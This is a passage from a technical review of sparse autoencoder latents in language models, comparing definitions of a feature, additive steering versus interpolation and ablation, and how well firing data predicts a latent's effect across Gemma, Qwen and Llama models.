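Decoder vectors did better than centroids when both were added to the activation, but centroids did better when both were used for interpolation. The gain therefore requires both a centroid and an edit that moves the activation towards it. With the better rule for each, the centroids' advantage in the mean is 23%, much less than the doubling of the median in the main experiment. A few latents that steer very well could explain this, since they would raise the SAE's mean but not its median.

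The scores have standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.21 across individual centroids and latents, so each mean has a standard error of up to about 0.02. The fall from 0.240 to 0.124 is far larger than that. The SAE's fall from 0.195 to 0.177, which the paper describes as sharp, could be due to chance unless the same latents' scores fell consistently.

The additive test also put centroids at an unnecessary disadvantage. A centroid is an average of whole activations, so it includes the large component they all share, and adding it to an activation adds that component a second time. Adding μ_k − m would have avoided this duplication. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from failing to enter a bounded region and how much from adding the wrong vector.

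Interpolation also changes several things at once. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates three possible reasons a steering method works: it may bring every token to the same concept score, turn the activation by the right angle, or preserve its length. For example, interpolating halfway towards a perpendicular vector of equal length shortens the activation by 29%. The test on Gemma doesn't distinguish these effects.

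The steering experiments used only the regions' centroids, not their loadings or boundaries. Training had initialized these centroids with k-means clustering, so steering towards plain k-means centroids as a comparison would show whether the Gaussian model adds anything to steering.

### One editing rule for every method

*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) applies interpolation to every method it compares. It covers six concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. Each method supplies a set of points meant to represent the concept. The test draws points from this set, moves the model's activation part of the way to each, and has a language model judge the output. The final score, also from 0 to 2, combines concept, fluency, adherence to the instruction and the diversity of the members mentioned.

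For the MFA, Appapogu and colleagues sampled points around the centroid that best matched the concept. For the SAE, they selected the latents that best predicted the concept and sampled points around the origin, within the span of those latents' decoder vectors. For factor analysis, they sampled points around the average activation of labelled examples of the concept. For a simpler baseline, they sampled around the same average, with equal variance in all directions.

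| Source of the points | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| SAE | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Factor analysis | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.23 |
| Average, all directions | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| None (prompting instead) | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.75 | 1.71 |

The MFA beat the SAE on two models and lost on the other two. The SAE did well on Gemma-3-27B and Llama even though interpolation suits it badly. Its points surround the origin, where activations don't lie, so moving an activation towards them mostly shrinks it. But when Appapogu and colleagues tried additive steering with methods that find a single vector, the outputs often covered only a few members of the concept.

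The MFA's losses may come from choosing the wrong centroid, or from using only one for a concept that spans several. On days of the week, the MFA scored 1.51 on Gemma-3-27B but only 0.32 on Llama, where the SAE scored 1.40. Factor analysis doesn't require choosing a centroid because it computes its centre from labelled examples, and it did better than the MFA on every model except Qwen.

A good centre mattered a great deal. Methods such as factor analysis consistently scored higher when they varied points around the concept's average than when they used the same directions through the origin. On Gemma-3-1B, the average was nearly enough by itself, since varying points equally in all directions around it scored about as well as the MFA. On the three larger models, that baseline did far worse than factor analysis, so the directions of variation also mattered there.

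## Whether an SAE feature is a direction, a region or a pair

Researchers use "SAE feature" to mean a latent's decoder vector, the set of inputs on which the latent fires, or its encoder and decoder together. The definition affects what a label means, when two latents count as the same, and what to conclude when steering fails. It also affects an argument that decoder vectors should steer badly because latents fire only inside regions.

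### The case for each definition

Most work identifies the feature with the decoder vector d_i. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that decoder vectors are the more natural representations because the decoder describes what activations consist of. They don't expect the encoder vector to represent a concept cleanly, because the encoder is a detector and its vector also has to cancel out whatever else varies in the activations. The decoder vector also fully determines the additive edit αd_i, so Khan and colleagues can use decoder vectors alone to predict part of how strongly a latent has to be steered.

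Zhang and colleagues instead treat a feature as the set of inputs on which the latent fires. They contrast the Platonic account of concepts, in which a concept exists independently of its instances, with class nominalism, in which a concept is the set of things it applies to. They argue that interpretability research follows class nominalism in practice, because researchers label latents by reading examples. A vector alone doesn't determine a set of examples, because two latents with the same encoder vector but different biases fire on different inputs. Hindupur and colleagues also rely on firing regions when they argue that a latent can specialise in one concept only if its region matches how the model arranges that concept.

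The pair definition covers both when a latent fires and what it adds. Liu and Deng pair the encoder vector w_i with the decoder vector d_i. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs d_i with the firing strength f_i, as a function of the input. The argument for a pair is that neither the firing set nor the decoder vector determines the other.

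| | Decoder vector | Firing set | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label describes | what adding the vector does | the inputs on which the latent fires | one or the other, so a full label has two parts |
| Two latents are the same if | their decoder vectors match | they fire on the same inputs | both sides match |
| If steering doesn't produce the labelled concept | the label is wrong | the label may still be right | the label may describe only the encoder side |

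The definitions lead to different interpretations of failed steering, as with the AI-disclaimer latent in Qwen3-1.7B. The examples that activated it most strongly were disclaimers, but strong steering removed disclaimers from the model's answers. The label is correct under the firing-set definition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, reasoning from the decoder vector, conclude that the label describes only part of the vector's range of effects.

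Some steering failures are not evidence for or against a label, whichever definition of a feature we use. Another latent in the same study, labelled "metaphysical questions", showed a similar rise and fall as the coefficient grew, but only because the text broke down. A decoder vector may also have no single effect to label. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that interventions on latents for factual attributes can shift the model's output along several directions at once.

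### How researchers test whether two latents are the same

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares SAEs of different sizes by adding latents from a larger one to a smaller one. An added latent contains new information if it improves the reconstruction, and duplicates information the smaller SAE already has if it makes the reconstruction worse. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper predicts the outcome from the highest cosine similarity between the added latent's decoder vector and those in the smaller SAE. Some latents had high cosine similarity with several latents in the smaller SAE, so a match isn't always one-to-one.

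For firing, Suvorikova and colleagues define an activation similarity:

ρ_ij = E[f_i f_j] / √(E[f_i²] E[f_j²])

where E is the average over tokens. It is 1 if the two firing strengths are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together. The result depends on the texts. Using a measure built from these similarities, they compared five SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. The SAEs disagreed about 2.6% more on texts about family than on texts about animals. This was in a very small model, and a comparison of ten SAEs in each of three larger models found no clear difference between the topics.

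In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) count a latent as shared between two SAEs only if both its encoder and decoder vectors match. They pair up the SAEs' latents once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector, and both pairings must give the latent the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this test, two SAEs with different random starting values shared 42% of their latents on Pythia 160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B. Where the two pairings disagreed, both cosines were usually low. So the decoder test and the pair test mostly agree for latents with a close counterpart, and the definitions give different answers in less typical cases.

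### When only the threshold changes

Suppose a latent fires at strength 10 on half of its active tokens and at strength 3 on the other half. If its threshold is raised from 2 to 6 and nothing else changes, it fires on half as many tokens.

This is the same feature under the decoder definition but a different one under the firing-set definition, with an F1 score of 0.67 between the old and new sets. The activation similarity is higher, at √(100/109), or 0.96, because it gives more weight to strong firings. The label would probably stay the same, since labels usually come from the strongest examples.

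The two definitions of a feature as a pair differ when a latent's bias or threshold changes but its vectors don't. Liu and Deng's pair contains only the vectors, so it stays the same, as do the encoder and decoder cosines that Paulo and Belrose use. Suvorikova and colleagues' pair includes the firing strength, so it changes. Their definition is better here because where a latent fires depends on its bias and threshold as well as its vectors.

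Additive steering has the same effect as before, but ablation now subtracts nothing on the weaker tokens, where it used to subtract 3d_i. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* makes the general point that the encoder, including its threshold, can influence the edit but not how the model responds to a given edit.

### When two latents share a decoder vector

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can be completely independent. In their proof, every activation is zg, where g is a fixed unit vector and z is a positive number. One latent fires when z is at most 2, and the other fires when z is above 2. Both have the decoder vector g, and the pair reconstructs every activation exactly, but the two latents never fire on the same activation. The first latent fires only between two parallel boundaries, which a single ReLU or JumpReLU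 latent can't do.

Ordinary ReLU latents can achieve the same separation if the activation also contains information about the context. Suppose activations are (s, 1) in one context and (s, −1) in another, with s between 0 and 5. Both latents have the decoder vector (1, 0) and a bias of −5.

| Latent | Encoder vector | Pre-activation at (3, 1) | Pre-activation at (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 5) | 3 | −7 |
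| 2 | (1, −5) | −7 | 3 |

Each latent gives the correct strength of 3 in its own context and does not fire in the other. The two latents are one feature listed twice under the decoder definition, but two features under the other two definitions. Their labels would differ, but adding 4 units of either decoder vector at (3, 1) gives the same activation, (7, 1). Zhang and Wang's pair of latents for "the" and "whose" is an approximate real example.

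Whether two latents do the same thing depends on whether you ablate them or steer with them. Suvorikova and colleagues also measure causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each latent is ablated. If the later layers respond linearly, causal similarity equals the activation similarity times the cosine between the effects of the two decoder vectors. It is then zero for latents 1 and 2 because they never fire together, even though steering with either has the same effect.

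Treating decoder vectors as the same is less safe when they are only nearly identical. Suppose two decoder vectors are proportional to u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but if the later layers ignore u and respond linearly to v, the two vectors have opposite effects on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues constructed this example to show that such cases are possible. It doesn't show how often they occur.

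Conversely, two latents can fire at the same strength on every input while their decoder vectors are perpendicular. The firing-set definition counts them as one feature but doesn't specify which vector to add when steering. Training discourages such duplicates, though.

### When a TopK dictionary gains a rival

The TopK example with two wedges shows how one latent's firing set can depend on another latent. With k = 2 and only latents 1 and 2, whose encoder vectors are (1, 0) and (2, 1), TopK keeps each latent whenever its pre-activation is positive, so latent 1 fires wherever x_1 > 0. Adding latent 3, with encoder vector (2, −1), shrinks latent 1's firing set to the two wedges where 0 < x_1 < |x_2|, so latent 1 no longer fires at (1, 0).

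None of latent 1's own numbers has changed, so it is still the same feature by the decoder definition and by Liu and Deng's version of the pair, but it is a different feature by the firing-set definition. Adding latents to a TopK dictionary could cause such changes throughout it. With fixed thresholds, adding a latent does not change when the others fire.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how easily the TopK selection changes. A latent's margin is how far its pre-activation would have to move, with all the others fixed, for the latent to enter or leave the selection. In five pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of Pythia models, ablating one latent changed which latents fired at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left it accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in firing strengths.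 In a comparable pair of ReLU SAEs, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5%.

These changes overstate what happens in the language model. Li compared two ways of predicting the next layer's firing strengths after an ablation, one that updates which latents are selected and one that keeps the original selection. Updating the selection predicted the firing strengths much better. But when Li converted the predictions back into activations, updating the selection was worse at predicting how the model's choice of verb form would change. The latents that entered or left implied a larger change than the model's activation underwent. Li tested only one task and one pair of SAEs, but the result is a reason not to treat every change in a TopK firing set as a change in what the model represents.

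Only a pair that includes the bias and the selection rule covers all these cases. The decoder vector is enough for additive steering alone, and the firing set is enough to describe where a latent fires.

### From firing regions to failed steering

The success of region-based methods such as the mixture of factor analyzers can suggest the following argument against steering with SAEs:

1. A latent fires only inside a region of activation space.
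2. It is therefore a region-defined feature.
3. Region-defined features resist additive steering.
4. Steering along decoder vectors should therefore fail.

Premise 1 is true of SAE features, as it is of any detector with a cutoff. A linear probe that outputs "yes" above some score also does so only inside a region, namely a halfspace.

Premise 2 is true only in the weak sense of "region-defined" that the latent fires on some set of activations. In a stronger sense, a region-defined feature consists in being near some location, so that moving too far in any direction loses it. Premise 1 supports only the weak sense. Shafran and colleagues, whose results make premise 3 plausible, describe SAEs as a method based on directions rather than regions and contrast them with their own method.

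Bhalla and colleagues draw a similar distinction for decoders. If firing strengths can be any nonnegative numbers, the possible reconstructions form a cone, and requiring the strengths to sum to 1 restricts them to a bounded polytope. With decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane and the polytope is the line segment between the two points. SpaDE's firing strengths sum to 1, so its reconstructions are bounded, but its encoder's outer latents still fire on regions that extend forever.

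Premise 3 needs the stronger sense. As the disc example showed, an activation can miss a bounded region or pass through it when a vector is added. No vector can keep an activation inside a bounded region as α grows, because x + αd eventually moves beyond any fixed distance. But if w_i·d_i is positive, adding enough of d_i brings any activation into latent i's halfspace, and adding more keeps it there.

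Repeatedly adding a vector keeps an activation inside a region only if the region extends without end in that vector's direction. An unbounded region may not meet this condition. The slab 1 < x_1 < 3 is unbounded vertically, but repeatedly adding (1, 0) carries an activation through it and out the other side. A convex cone extends without end in the direction of any vector that points into its interior, and adding enough of such a vector brings any activation into the cone and keeps it there.

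The argument therefore uses "region-defined" in the weak sense in premise 2 and in the strong sense in premise 3. Premise 3 is false for halfspaces if the term has the weak sense throughout, and premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1 if it has the strong sense.

There is also a gap between premises 3 and 4, because the language model doesn't run the SAE's encoder. Steering that doesn't move an activation into a feature's firing region would be expected to fail only if the model's later layers responded to that same region.

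Steering along decoder vectors sometimes works. For one Qwen latent, labelled "humans creating art", Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a steady response as the coefficient changed, with no reversal.

### What remains of the argument

A version of premise 3 still holds if "region" means only the part of the halfspace that real activations occupy. That part may be bounded, and Shafran and colleagues cite evidence that activations form clusters instead of filling the space evenly. An additive edit can then make the latent fire without moving the activation close to the examples its label is based on.

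But an edit can work without producing a natural activation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steers with function vectors, which researchers extract from examples of a task to make a model perform it. The vectors were much longer than natural changes in the activations. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four other vectors of the same length ranged from −0.32 to 0.09, so the effect depended on the edit's direction and not just its size. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.54, but three comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. These were not SAE decoder vectors, but they show that the effect of an edit far outside the natural range can be specific to the right vector in one model and not in another.

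The argument is also somewhat persuasive for TopK latents, because an edit can move an activation into a latent's region and out again. Li's margin shows this in the two-wedge example. The table again starts from (−1, 2) and uses the decoder vector (1, 0).

| α | Pre-activation of latent 1 | Pre-activation of latent 3 | Margin of latent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
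| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Latent 1's pre-activation doubles while its margin falls to zero, because latent 3's pre-activation rises twice as fast.

For a TopK SAE without encoder biases, a latent keeps firing at large α only if its decoder vector points into one of the cones that make up its region. In the example, d_1 points into the gap between the two wedges, so latent 1 eventually stops firing. The edit still moves the activation along d_1 after that, so steering may still work outside the region.

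### A direction plus a cutoff

Defenders of the decoder definition can reply that describing features as regions adds little. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent computes a linear score and compares it with a fixed cutoff, so its halfspace is just a direction plus that cutoff. On this view, the feature is still a direction.

This reply is right about the shape of the region, and it is enough to refute the four-premise argument. But the cutoff is along the encoder vector w_i, while steering uses the decoder vector d_i. The two vectors are the same only in special cases, such as SAEs with tied weights.

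Combining the cutoff with the wrong vector gives a different detector. In the earlier example with two overlapping features, d_1 gave a high score when feature 1 was absent, so a cutoff on that score could make the latent fire by mistake. Under TopK, the other latents' pre-activations determine the cutoff separately for each token, so it isn't a property of the latent itself.

"A direction plus a cutoff" therefore describes the encoder accurately, but whether steering will make the latent fire also depends on the alignment score w_i·d_i.

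## What a latent's firing does and does not tell us about its effect

A latent that looks relevant from its firing may be a poor choice for an intervention, as Guo, Li and Chen show with an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They selected 39 latents for this kind of question, using a statistic that measures how latents vary with the model's confidence in its answers. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. They picked the example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

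### Two models that agree on every text

The proof by Guo, Li and Chen described earlier shows that firing data can leave the effect of an edit completely open. It uses a linear term that is zero on every natural activation, meaning every activation that a real text produces. Let F(x) be the model's output as a function of the activation x, let x_1 be one natural activation, and let v be a unit vector perpendicular to every difference between natural activations. For any number t, the second response function is

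F_t(x) = F(x) + t v·(x − x_1)

Both functions give the same correlations, probe coefficients and lists of top examples. After steering, the functions differ by tα(v·d_i), so if v·d_i is nonzero, we can choose t to give the edit any effect, positive or negative.

For example, suppose two texts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) and outputs 1 and 3. If x_1 and x_2 now denote the two coordinates, the function x_1 + t x_2 fits these data for every t. Adding the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) changes the output by 0.6 + 0.8t, which is 0.6 for t = 0 and −1 for t = −2. Assuming that the function is smooth doesn't help determine t, because the linear term t x_2 doesn't make it any less smooth.

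With enough texts, the activations may vary in every direction, and then no such v exists. But a similar problem remains if they lie on a curved surface. On a circle of radius 1, the term t(‖x‖² − 1) is zero everywhere, so we cannot detect it from activations there. But if we add a vector of length s to points spread evenly around the circle, the term adds ts² to the average output.

The theorem limits what we can infer from activations and outputs alone. Firing may still be a good guide to a latent's effect in practice, since training may produce later layers that respond predictably, but we need experiments to find out how often it misleads us. Anyone with the model's weights can run the edit, or compute the gradient of F, which gives the effect of a small edit in any direction.

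### Three sources of error

To compare firing with effect on the same scale, Guo, Li and Chen convert firing data into a numerical prediction. They fit a straight line that predicts the output from the activation's component along d_i at the last token of the prompt. The slope of this line times the average change in that component is the probe-implied change. They compare it with the attribution, which is the average over texts of the edit's dot product with the gradient of F. The difference between the two is exactly

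probe-implied change − attribution = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance term

They call the curvature term the Stein residual. In each of these examples from the paper, a single term accounts for the whole difference:

| Natural activations | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | curvature |
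| two coordinates, always equal | the second coordinate | add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | omitted variable |
| 0 and 2 | x²/4 | set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | covariance |

In the first row, a line through the two observations has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both points. In the second row, the first coordinate predicts the output only because it always equals the second coordinate, and after the edit the two are no longer equal. SAE latents can have this problem when several of them fire together on the same concept.

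In the third row, the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. Both the edit and the slope are zero at x = 0, and at x = 2 the edit is −2 and the slope is 1. The average of the products is −1, while the product of the averages is −0.5.

The third row also shows a limit of attributions. Setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1 on one text and doesn't change it on the other, so the average change is −0.5. The gradient estimate is wrong here because it extrapolates the slope at x = 2 all the way to 0. The probe gets the correct average because the edit moves one natural activation onto another, where the output is already known.

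### Why ablation and steering can disagree

Additive steering makes the same edit on every text, so the covariance term is zero. The term can matter for ablation, because the encoder determines which tokens change and by how much. In the next example, a latent fires on one of four texts, and the later layers respond linearly on each text. Sensitivity means the change in output per unit of the decoder vector.

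| | Text where the latent fires | Each of the other three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing strength | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Change from ablation | −8 | 0 | −2 |
| Change from steering, α = 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

Ablating the latent and adding its decoder vector to every text both lower the average output. The ablation result suggests that the latent raises the output, but adding the vector lowers the output on three of the four texts, which brings the average down.

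Such covariances are common in trained SAEs. Guo, Li and Chen split each latent's ablation attribution into two parts, one from its average firing strength and average sensitivity, and one from the covariance between firing strength and sensitivity. The covariance part was larger for 17–52% of latent-task pairs, depending on the model, and reversed the sign of the total for 4–26%.

Ablation can also miss a real effect when several latents support the same behaviour. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that assistant models adopt, found in a preliminary check that ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour known to be tied to it. The study therefore relies on steering, which can bring out a behaviour even if other latents also support it. Steering is more sensitive for this reason, but it doesn't show how much the latent contributes to the model's ordinary output.

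### Tests on four models

Guo, Li and Chen tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE for each. They used tasks such as naming capitals, simple arithmetic and completing repeated patterns. They ablated one latent at a time on held-out prompts and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer. The table shows how often each kind of prediction had the right sign, and how well it correlated with the measured changes within a task.

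| Model | Sign right, gradient | Sign right, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Gradients predicted the sign of the effect well in all four models, but they predicted its size much less accurately in the Gemma models.

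The probe scores worse than guessing largely because the test counts a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change when a latent doesn't fire there. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected pairs had a real attribution but a probe-implied change near zero. Almost none of these latents fired at the last token.

When Guo, Li and Chen made the probes fairer by fitting them to averages over the whole prompt, nearly every latent got a nonzero prediction. But the sign still disagreed with the attribution in 16–54% of cases, and the probes typically overstated the size of the effect by a factor of about 3 to 18. Firing data was still a weak guide to a latent's effect, though not as weak as one would conclude from the 17–35%.

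Steering with very small steps gave a similar result for the ten latents with the largest probe coefficients on each task. The gradient had the right sign for all 380 pairs of latents and tasks, but the probe coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. Some overstatement was to be expected because these latents were chosen for their large coefficients. But among latents selected by the association statistic, the attribution was also typically only 3–5% of the coefficient.

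The gradient predicted an edit's effect less reliably as the edit grew. When the edit was as large as the latent's highest recorded contribution, the prediction still had the right sign for about 95–98% of the latents selected by association. At five times that size, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted value for 65–74% of them. Predicting the effect of strong steering therefore requires running the model at that strength.

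The choice of measure also affects which latents look useful. Guo, Li and Chen compared rankings in 28 model-task combinations, using edits as large as each latent's highest contribution. The attribution ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first in 16, the association statistic in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1. All these tests measure the probability of one short answer, so they don't cover the style or content of longer text.

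### The same edit can change the output in different ways

A latent's average effect can hide large differences between contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, by Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, examines these differences by ablating each latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active and comparing the resulting logit changes across the whole vocabulary. Removing latent i always moves the activation along −d_i, so if the later layers were linear, the logit changes would also lie along one direction.

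They studied two groups of latents in three SAEs, each with about 65,000 latents, at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Value-like latents are tied to stable facts, in this case which country a city is in. They found these by searching for latents that could change the model's answer about the country. Pointer-like latents support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. These were active on at least 90% of a task's examples.

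The pointer-like latents affected the model's answers. In one task, the model had to find trigger words in a list and give the label the prompt assigned to them. Ablating nine pointer-like latents of the TopK SAE together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others with similar firing left it at 93.6% on average.

But few latents had a consistent direction of effect. The table covers the value-like latents that were active in at least eight contexts with a measurable effect. The last SAE is a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE, a version of BatchTopK that also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one.

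| SAE | Latents | One consistent direction | Variation along a few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Most of the remaining latents had scattered effects or fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for. Of the 239 pointer-like cases, only three had one consistent direction, and another three varied along a few dimensions.

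We should expect a copying latent to have scattered effects, because helping to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another requires raising the logits of different words. Its role can be consistent even though no list of promoted words describes it. A fixed decoder vector might still strengthen copying in every prompt, with the context determining the word. Hoang and colleagues suggest that fixed vectors may not be enough to control such operations, but they didn't test steering.

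The consistency measure may also make effects look more scattered than they are. It scales every change in the logits to the same length before comparing directions, and it includes practically any nonzero change. A latent with a strong, consistent effect in ten contexts and a tiny, irregular effect in fifty would therefore look inconsistent. Comparing only the larger changes would show how much this matters.

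These results are consistent with Liu and Deng's ablation test, described earlier, in which decoder vectors affected their top predicted token. Ablating a latent can reliably lower one token's logit while changing other tokens' logits differently in each context. A label such as "promotes 'ice'" may then be right about that token but omit the ablation's other effects.

### One latent at five steering strengths

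Additive steering can also have a different kind of effect as its strength grows. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend testing each latent on a "steering grid" that varies both the coefficient and the vectors added. They compare a single decoder vector, a sum of several, and random vectors that distort the activation by a similar amount.

Their main example is the Qwen3-1.7B latent from earlier sections labelled "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as whether it was sentient, and sampled 12 answers per question at each coefficient. The last column of the table gives the share of answers that repeated no five-word sequence and had a reasonably varied vocabulary.

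| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers without heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| 500 | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer in both directions. At 500, a contemplative style replaced them, and words typical of that style rose from 0.6 to 15.2 per hundred.

A standard detector for looping text flagged none of the answers at 500, because it detects only a single word or character repeated many times in a row and misses recycled phrases. Another common check measures how predictable the text is to the unsteered model. It scores repetitive text better than a coherent change of style, because repetition is easier to predict. At 1,000, every answer was heavily repetitive, so the absence of disclaimers there is weak evidence about the vector's meaning.

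We also have reason to doubt the original label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the four examples with the strongest firing to two independent instances of Claude Opus 4.7 and asked for a short description. Both described introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers, although two of the four examples opened with one. If the label were "introspective reflection", we would expect steering to produce something like a contemplative voice. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from a poor summary of the firing examples rather than a gap between firing and effect. The examples also came only from answers to the study's own prompts, so a broader collection of texts might have led to a better label.

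The Gemma-2-2B latent that produced a "we" voice gives cleaner evidence. Its label combined AI disclaimers with comparisons to humans, which would not lead a reader to expect a collective voice. Yet subtracting 200 units of its decoder vector raised the share of answers that spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, and 89% of the answers were free of heavy repetition. The share with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, so most answers contained both.

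It is unclear how common such cases are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 latents in the Qwen model for similar switches, and the only one their rule flagged turned out to be repeated tokens separated by commas. This doesn't show that switches are rare, because the rule couldn't detect the disclaimer latent's switch, and the Qwen model's text was usually already repetitive at the coefficients that changed its style.

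### Subtracting three decoder vectors together

Latents' labels may be even less useful for predicting the effects of combined edits. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took the Qwen disclaimer latent and two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos", and subtracted 500 units of all three decoder vectors. When asked for a tomato soup recipe, the model kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes and names. Subtracting 500 units of any one vector alone left such answers intact.

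A sum of three vectors is longer than any one of them, so a fair comparison uses edits of similar size. The table shows how often each edit produced this kind of placeholder text across six prompts.

| Edit | Answers with placeholder text |
|---|---|
| These three decoder vectors together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| Philosophy-of-mind vector alone, twice the coefficient | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Five other sets of three decoder vectors | 0 of 360 |
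| 50 random vectors | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |

The true rate for random vectors is probably lower still, since most of those six answers contained only ordinary bracketed text or a loop. The other sets of decoder vectors also damaged answers, often with more looping than the original three, but unlike the original three they produced no placeholder text.

The comparison with the single vector is less certain because the uncertainty ranges of the two rates overlap slightly. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting one decoder vector damaged ordinary answers about as much as subtracting three when the edits were the same size. Random vectors of that size caused no looping in that model.

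Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three latents are jointly necessary for writing text with real content. Subtracting the latents' decoder vectors can't establish this, because subtraction changes the activation even where a latent doesn't fire. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose these latents because they fired more on introspective answers than on practical ones such as recipes. If the latents didn't fire on the recipe, there was no contribution to remove, and the edit just added a large negative amount of each vector. Ablating all three on the same prompts would help show whether the text lost its content because the latents' contributions were removed or because negative vectors were added, since ablation leaves the activation unchanged wherever the latents don't fire.

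### Whether large coefficients test the label

One objection to the steering grid is that its coefficients push activations far outside their natural range. The experiment would then measure how the model responds to unusual activations, and the label could still be right about ordinary ones. This objection has some force, because the philosophy-of-mind latent fired, on average over tokens, about 12 units more strongly on philosophical answers than on practical ones. A coefficient of 500 is many times its usual contribution, unless its decoder vector is very long or its peaks are far above this average.

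An experiment can still be valid when it pushes activations outside their natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention produce unnatural activations, and distinguishes harmless cases from "pernicious" ones. An unnatural activation may be harmless if the network processes it as it would a natural one, but it is misleading if it triggers computation that natural inputs would not.

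Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compare an edit with random vectors of the same size, which shows whether the edit's effect depends on its direction. This comparison doesn't show that the effect is part of the model's normal behaviour, because a particular direction could be especially good at breaking the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* adds a control for this by shrinking the steering vector to the size of a natural change in the activation and checking whether it still works.

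*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how Gemma 3 states its confidence in an answer by editing the model's activations. The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and lengths within 10% of theirs, so they differed from the originals about as much as natural activations at that position differ from one another. Edits at the next token position changed the activation by a similar amount but had a markedly different effect on the stated confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the result.

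No such check supports the disclaimer latent's results at coefficients of 500 and 1,000, so they are weak evidence about what the latent contributes when it fires in ordinary text. They are still relevant to steering, because anyone who chooses that latent by its label and uses those coefficients will get contemplation or repetition instead of disclaimers. *Many Are My Names* cautiously sets steering strength based on the latent's peak activation and interprets only the direction and consistency of the effect, not how it changes with the coefficient.

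The objection is much weaker against the ablation studies, because ablation removes only what the latent was contributing. Guo, Li and Chen found that predictions from firing data could be wrong at those natural strengths, and Hoang and colleagues found effects that varied with context. The activations in both studies may still be unnatural, since removing one latent can leave a combination that no text produces. Hoang and colleagues also replaced each activation with its SAE reconstruction before and after the ablation, which further departs from the original model. But these ablations don't use coefficients many times larger than a latent's usual firing strength, so excessive steering can't explain why firing predicted their effects poorly.

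## Which decoder vectors steer well

Some decoder vectors bring out the labelled concept in fluent text, while others have little effect until the text breaks down. Several studies have tried to predict which vectors will do which. Most of these studies use or respond to *AxBench* (January 2025), which found that SAEs steered far worse than a simple prompt.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

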